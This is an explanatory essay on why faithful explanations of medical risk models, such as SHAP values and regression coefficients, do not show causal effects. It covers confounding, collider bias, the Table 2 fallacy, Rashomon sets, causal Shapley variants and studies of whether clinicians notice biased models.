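The Cox model that Yan and colleagues built shows exactly how it uses a prescription for loop diuretics to predict falls, but not whether stopping the drug would prevent them. Doctors prescribe these drugs for conditions such as heart failure, and people with heart failure may fall more often whether or not they take them. For the same reason, a faithful explanation of a neural network's prediction does not establish that changing an input would change the outcome.

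### Four ways to be misled

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to keep these questions apart. An arrow in such a diagram marks a possible effect of one thing on another. A plausible diagram for the disease in the example risk model has these arrows:

- age → blood pressure → disease
- age → disease
- kidney disease → blood pressure, and kidney disease → disease
- smoking → disease → smoking status at the interview

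The survey has no column for kidney disease, which is a confounder, or common cause, of high blood pressure and the disease. Suppose that 10% of people have kidney disease at every age, that all of them have high blood pressure, and that kidney disease raises the risk from 1% to 6%. Suppose also that neither age nor blood pressure has any effect on the disease. As before, 60% of older people and 20% of younger people have high blood pressure. A network that knows only age and blood pressure would learn these risks:

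| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 60 or over | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

All of these predictions are correct, yet lowering people's blood pressure would prevent nothing.

Old age also looks protective among people with high blood pressure, although average risk is the same in both age groups. This is collider bias. A collider is a variable affected by two others, and here both age and kidney disease affect blood pressure. Half of the younger people with high blood pressure have kidney disease, compared with one in six of the older ones, whose high blood pressure is usually due to age. For an older person with high blood pressure, the exact marginal SHAP values are −0.60 percentage points for age and +0.93 for blood pressure. The conditional values are −0.28 and +0.61, so old age looks protective with either version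 of SHAP.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, a reading of 135 means a 66% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 7% after 80 grams. A good model must therefore predict a lower risk after a bigger breakfast for the same reading, and SHAP values correctly show this. A reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

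Mediation causes a different error. Suppose there is no hidden kidney disease and the coefficients in the example risk model are true causal effects. Age then acts partly through blood pressure, a mediator. Being 60 or over raises the average risk from 2.5% to 14.4%, an increase of 11.9 percentage points. If older people had the blood pressures of younger people, the increase would be 9.7 points. The model's age terms describe only this smaller, direct effect. Adding more columns that age affects, such as kidney function, would shrink the age terms further without making age any less harmful.

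Reverse causation occurs when the disease changes the values recorded in a column. Suppose that smoking doubles the odds of the disease and that 20% of people without it smoke. Then a third of those who develop the disease were smokers. If half of these smokers quit after diagnosis, only a sixth of people with the disease still smoke when they are surveyed, and the odds ratio for current smoking is 0.8. A faithful explanation of a network trained on the survey data would show current smoking as protective.

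### The Table 2 fallacy

These errors do not come from the network or from SHAP. A logistic regression fits the breakfast data perfectly, with a coefficient of −0.16 per gram of carbohydrate, and a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from that coefficient.

Epidemiologists know a common form of this mistake as the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in a paper often lists the adjusted odds ratios for every variable in one regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

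log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ HIV + β₂ smoking + β₃ age

In their diagram, age affects smoking, both affect HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. If the regression is correct, β₁ is the total effect of HIV. But β₂ leaves out any effect that smoking has through HIV, and β₃ leaves out the effects of age through smoking and HIV. The three odds ratios in the table therefore measure different kinds of effect.

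Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV estimate remains valid because adjusting for smoking blocks the new path, but the smoking estimate is now confounded. The age estimate is also biased, because smoking has become a collider between age and the unmeasured variable, as blood pressure was between age and kidney disease. The analyst cannot avoid these problems by dropping smoking, because estimating the effect of HIV requires adjusting for it.

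Interactions have the same problem. If the odds ratio for HIV is higher among smokers, the difference may be real but come from the unmeasured variable, in which case quitting smoking would not change the effect of HIV. The same caution applies to an EBM's heat map for a pair of columns.

The remedy is to fit a separate model for each causal question. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a lesson from the makers of a causal-diagram tool, concludes that readers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect. The same limit applies to additive models, because each curve adjusts for all the other columns. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* reports that linear and additive models both assign importance to suppressors. These are columns that help a prediction only by removing noise from another column, as breakfast does. The paper proposes importance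 scores based on each column's own relationship with the outcome.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a suppressor that could appear in almost any health survey. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model still needs age to determine whether a reading is high for that person's age. The age term would be negative, and deleting it would make the predictions worse.

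Transparency makes some of these patterns easier to find, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but explaining them still takes medical knowledge.

### How survey papers word their findings

Most research of this kind now uses SHAP. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* found it in 63 of 76 publications, and *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found it in 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method. The conclusions researchers draw from it vary widely.

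In *Interpretable machine learning framework to predict gout associated with dietary fiber*, Cao and Hu (2024) trained boosted trees on data from 12,645 NHANES participants. In the SHAP plot, low fibre intake and a high triglyceride-glucose index, a marker of insulin resistance, raised the predicted chance of gout. They conclude that eating more fibre and lowering the index are "beneficial in reducing the potential risk of gout".

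The data cannot support this advice. Participants reported whether a doctor had ever told them they had gout, and then described their current diet, which they may have changed after the diagnosis. Some may also have quit smoking because of their health. Among people with gout, 41% were former smokers and 17% were current smokers, compared with 23% and 20% of the others, although people with gout were also older and had had more time to quit. The model also included uric acid, which forms the crystals that cause gout. If fibre or insulin resistance affected gout through uric acid, the model would attribute much of that effect to uric acid.

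Papers sometimes make a causal claim and qualify it in the same passage. *Predictive modeling and socioeconomic determinants of diarrhea in children under five*, a study from Ethiopia, says that it advances "knowledge of the causes and risk factors of diarrhea". A few sentences later, it concedes that machine learning makes causal effects hard to interpret, then offers SHAP scores as a way to clarify how the variables are connected to the outcome. SHAP scores cannot supply causal information that the model lacks.

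Salimi, Ghahramani and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES*, report that trouble sleeping contributed most to their model's predictions, and that removing the three sleep columns lowered the AUROC from 0.726 to 0.611. But the questionnaire that defines the outcome also asks about disturbed sleep and fatigue, so the predictors partly overlap with the outcome. The explanation may be faithful to the model, but it is weak evidence that poor sleep causes depression. The researchers also did not use survey weights.

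*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Significant Fibrosis in Steatotic Liver Disease* (Njei and Kanmounye, 2026), a study of liver scarring among 7,056 NHANES participants, presents SHAP as a way to characterise a model's behaviour and possible failures. Two of its individual examples show why this description is right. The model gave a risk of 2.2% to a person who had significant scarring and 8.9% to one who did not. The SHAP plots for these two people explain why the model ranked them in the wrong order, but not why one of them had scarring.

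In *Factors associated with the unmet need for spacing and limiting family planning*, Alam and Rois (2026) studied women in Bangladesh who wanted to delay or stop having children but were not using contraception. They are similarly careful about SHAP values, calling them exploratory descriptions of the algorithm, not causal predictors, and they base their conclusions on a regression instead. But they then write that having four or more children "greatly increased the likelihood" of unmet need for spacing births, with an odds ratio of 20.6, and that wealth was "protective" against unmet need for limiting them. This wording treats coefficients from one regression as causal effects, which is the Table 2 fallacy. In the raw data, unmet need for spacing was most common among women with no children, at 8.7%, so the odds ratio must depend heavily on what else the regression holds fixed, probably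 age above all. Having many children can also be a result of earlier unmet need.

Writing that "larger waists raised the predicted risk" is safer because it describes what the model does. The claim that larger waists raise the risk of disease itself needs other evidence.

### How often explanations recover the facts

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated explanations of the model as evidence about relationships in the data. The share was 16.1% in leading journals. All the papers were business research, and the rate in epidemiology could be higher or lower.

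Wang and colleagues also measured how often the inference works, using 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 rows each. The datasets varied in the number of columns, the correlation between columns, and the numbers of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate model they could find, explained it, and compared the explanation with the rule that had generated the outcome. One score measured how often the explanation correctly showed whether the outcome rose or fell when a column changed. The other was the rank correlation between the columns' importances in the explanation and their true importances.

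Both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but results were much worse on some datasets. SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5 in its worst cases, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time in its worst cases, no better than guessing. Correlation between columns lowered the scores most. More accurate models had better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee good ones.

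Health surveys are harder to interpret than these simulations because they can omit confounders, such as kidney disease. The simulated outcomes depended only on columns in the table and random noise, so an explanation that passed this test perfectly could still be wrong about causes in a real survey. The life-course simulation of Coupland and colleagues had no hidden confounders either.

### Equally accurate models that use different columns

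A single SHAP plot does not show that other models might have predicted just as well. Statisticians call the existence of such equally good models the Rashomon effect, a term Leo Breiman applied to models in 2001. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform within some tolerance of the best.

In the example risk model, the full network has an AUROC of 0.775. The best network that ignores blood pressure still reaches 0.762, because age carries much of the same information. An analyst who accepts any model within 0.02 of the best AUROC would accept both. Blood pressure's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.23 in the first network and 0 in the second, while age's rises from 0.78 to 0.87. Smoking's stays at 0.33, since smoking is unrelated to the other two columns.

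Wang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. For each of their 81 datasets, they compared ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. On average, a column's rank varied by about 10% of the number of columns, but in one dataset, one column ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. These models came from several families, so they may disagree more than retrained versions of a single network would. But Hammer and colleagues got uneven explanations from ten training runs, which suggests that the starting seed can also matter.

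An analyst can report this variation as a range of importances:

1. Choose a measure of accuracy and a tolerance before looking at any explanations.
2. Train many networks with different seeds, resampled training data and penalties.
3. Keep the networks within the tolerance on people they were not trained on.
4. Explain all of them with the same SHAP version, scale and background sample.
5. Report the lowest, middle and highest importance of each column.

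Retraining may never produce the network that ignores blood pressure, because training tends to use any column that helps. The analyst should therefore also train networks with each important column removed in turn and check whether they stay within the tolerance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) cites the Shapley variable importance cloud, which similarly combines Shapley importances from many nearly optimal models.

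Checking whether good models agree on their explanations is a useful way to spot unreliable ones. In the simulations, SHAP rankings tended to be more accurate on datasets where the models agreed on them, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the rankings, with a correlation of 0.09. But agreement cannot detect confounding. In the kidney disease example, every accurate model would show high blood pressure as harmful, because the data contain that pattern.

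### Error bars that are too short

Importances also vary with the sample of people, and researchers rarely report by how much. In a survey of medical papers, *CLE-SH* (2024) found only one that applied statistics to SHAP values, and that paper did not use the statistics to check its results. The survey also found that 81.8% of papers omitted dependence plots, which show how a column's SHAP value changes with the column's value.

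An error bar computed from one fixed network is misleading because it ignores how the model would change if it were fitted to a different sample. Suppose that a sample of 5,000 respondents from the example population includes about 360 with the disease. Averaging the network's absolute SHAP values over these people gives blood pressure an importance of 0.23, with a standard error of only 0.001. Across such samples, even a logistic regression with exactly the right terms would estimate the blood pressure coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.12, which gives its importance a standard error of about 0.06, or 60 times the error for the fixed network.

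*φ-Table* adds statistical columns to a SHAP ranking of a fixed model. It selects the columns with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions, after standardising everything:

prediction = α + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k + error

The table lists each column's SHAP importance beside its coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value. It also gives the share of the variation in predictions that the regression reproduces, and a score for how stable the coefficients are when the analyst resamples the people whose predictions are being explained.

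The coefficients are useful because importance doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction. If a model's output depends on x₁² and x₁ is spread symmetrically around zero, x₁ can have the highest SHAP importance but a coefficient of zero. The p-values apply to the model's predictions, not to the disease. Explaining predictions for more people makes the p-values smaller, even if the network learned its pattern from a handful of cases. The resampling also does not retrain the network, so the table leaves out the larger error in the blood pressure example.

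To include that error, the analyst has to resample the survey, retrain the network and recompute the importances many times. For NHANES, this means resampling whole sampling areas, because people in the same area resemble one another. Mean absolute SHAP values cannot be negative, so useless columns also get positive scores. To see how high a score can be by chance, the analyst also needs to add a column of coin tosses and compare the other columns with it. In the example with 5,000 respondents, that column would have an average importance of about 0.05.

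Another approach is to define importance without reference to any single model. If V is the best accuracy that any model could reach in the population, then

importance of column j = V(all columns) − V(all columns except j)

For blood pressure in the example, this is 0.775 − 0.762, or about 0.013 in AUROC. The R package *vimp*, which *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* also cites, estimates such differences with confidence intervals. Like conditional shuffling, these differences measure the accuracy lost without a column, not what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure fell.

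### Estimating an effect

To estimate a causal effect, the analyst starts with the question rather than the network, naming one exposure and one outcome and stating what change in the exposure is of interest. The analyst then draws the causal diagram and works out which variables to adjust for. If the aim is a total effect, these include confounders but not mediators or consequences of the outcome. *Decoding the genomic symphony* gives a similar order of steps for causal machine learning, ending with checks of the result's robustness.

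Neural networks can then do the parts that are pure prediction. Let t be 1 for people with the exposure and 0 for the others, y the outcome, and x the variables to adjust for. One network learns m₁(x) and m₀(x), the risks with and without the exposure, and another learns e(x), the probability of having the exposure. These are called nuisance functions, because the calculation needs them but nobody is interested in them for their own sake. A standard estimate of the average effect on risk is

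average of [m₁(x) − m₀(x) + t(y − m₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − t)(y − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))]

The first two terms compare the predicted risks, and the others correct that comparison using the prediction errors for people with and without the exposure. The correction makes the method doubly robust, meaning that in large samples the estimate is right if either the risk model or the exposure model is right. Analysts usually train the networks on one part of the data and apply them to the rest, so that overfitting does not distort the result.

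The answer is one number with a confidence interval, so readers can understand it without an explanation of the networks. But it still depends on the diagram. If kidney disease is missing from x, better networks will only estimate the confounded difference more precisely. Measuring kidney disease would solve part of the problem in the earlier example. Among people without it, the risk is 1% with or without high blood pressure, so the estimated effect is zero. But everyone with kidney disease has high blood pressure, so for them 1 − e(x) is zero and the formula fails. No statistical method can estimate from these data how normal blood pressure would change their risk.

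A single survey interview also cannot show whether a diet came before a diagnosis. Linking NHANES participants to records of later deaths, as in the mortality data that Chen and colleagues used, at least ensures that the measurements came before the outcome.

SHAP can play a supporting role in such a study. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses it to indicate how strongly each measured variable confounds an effect, though it cannot do this for unmeasured variables.

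### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Some researchers build the diagram into the Shapley value itself. Martin and Haufe change the context in which each column gets its credit. Let T be the columns already in the group. An ordinary conditional Shapley value compares people who happen to have certain values of T. Their version, cc-Shapley, asks what column j reveals about the outcome Y after someone has set T to those values, which they write as do(T):

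contribution = E[Y | xⱼ, do(T)] − E[Y | do(T)]

Setting a patient's glucose by intervention would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast would then carry no information about diabetes, so its cc-Shapley value is zero. In a second invented example, diabetes and a high body mass index both raise blood glucose and average blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look protective, but cc-Shapley values restore the expected positive association.

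Other causal variants give different results on the breakfast example. Do-Shapley values, which also set column j by intervention, assign zero to every column because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output rather than the outcome, again give breakfast a negative value. A modified form of asymmetric Shapley values handles breakfast correctly, but Martin and Haufe find it inconsistent when there are mediators.

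The cc-Shapley value is not an effect estimate either. Glucose gets a large positive value because it indicates diabetes, although lowering a patient's glucose for one test would not cure the disease. The method also requires the correct diagram, with no common causes missing. Algorithms can recover a diagram from data in special cases, such as linear relationships with non-normal noise, but experts usually have to supply it. An epidemiologist with a diagram that reliable can usually estimate the effect of interest directly.

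### Whether doctors notice a faulty model

Researchers often argue that explanations will help doctors spot a model that relies on the wrong things. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 American clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

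Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Seeing a biased model's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, which show only vaguely what a model has learned. A SHAP chart with a long bar labelled "age" might be easier to question, but age is a plausible reason to suspect pneumonia, and many doctors could accept the explanation.

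Transparent models do not necessarily make errors easier to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments than people who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had too much information. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual features. For a disease model, a warning that a patient is unlike the people in the training data may therefore help a doctor more than another chart showing how the model made its prediction.
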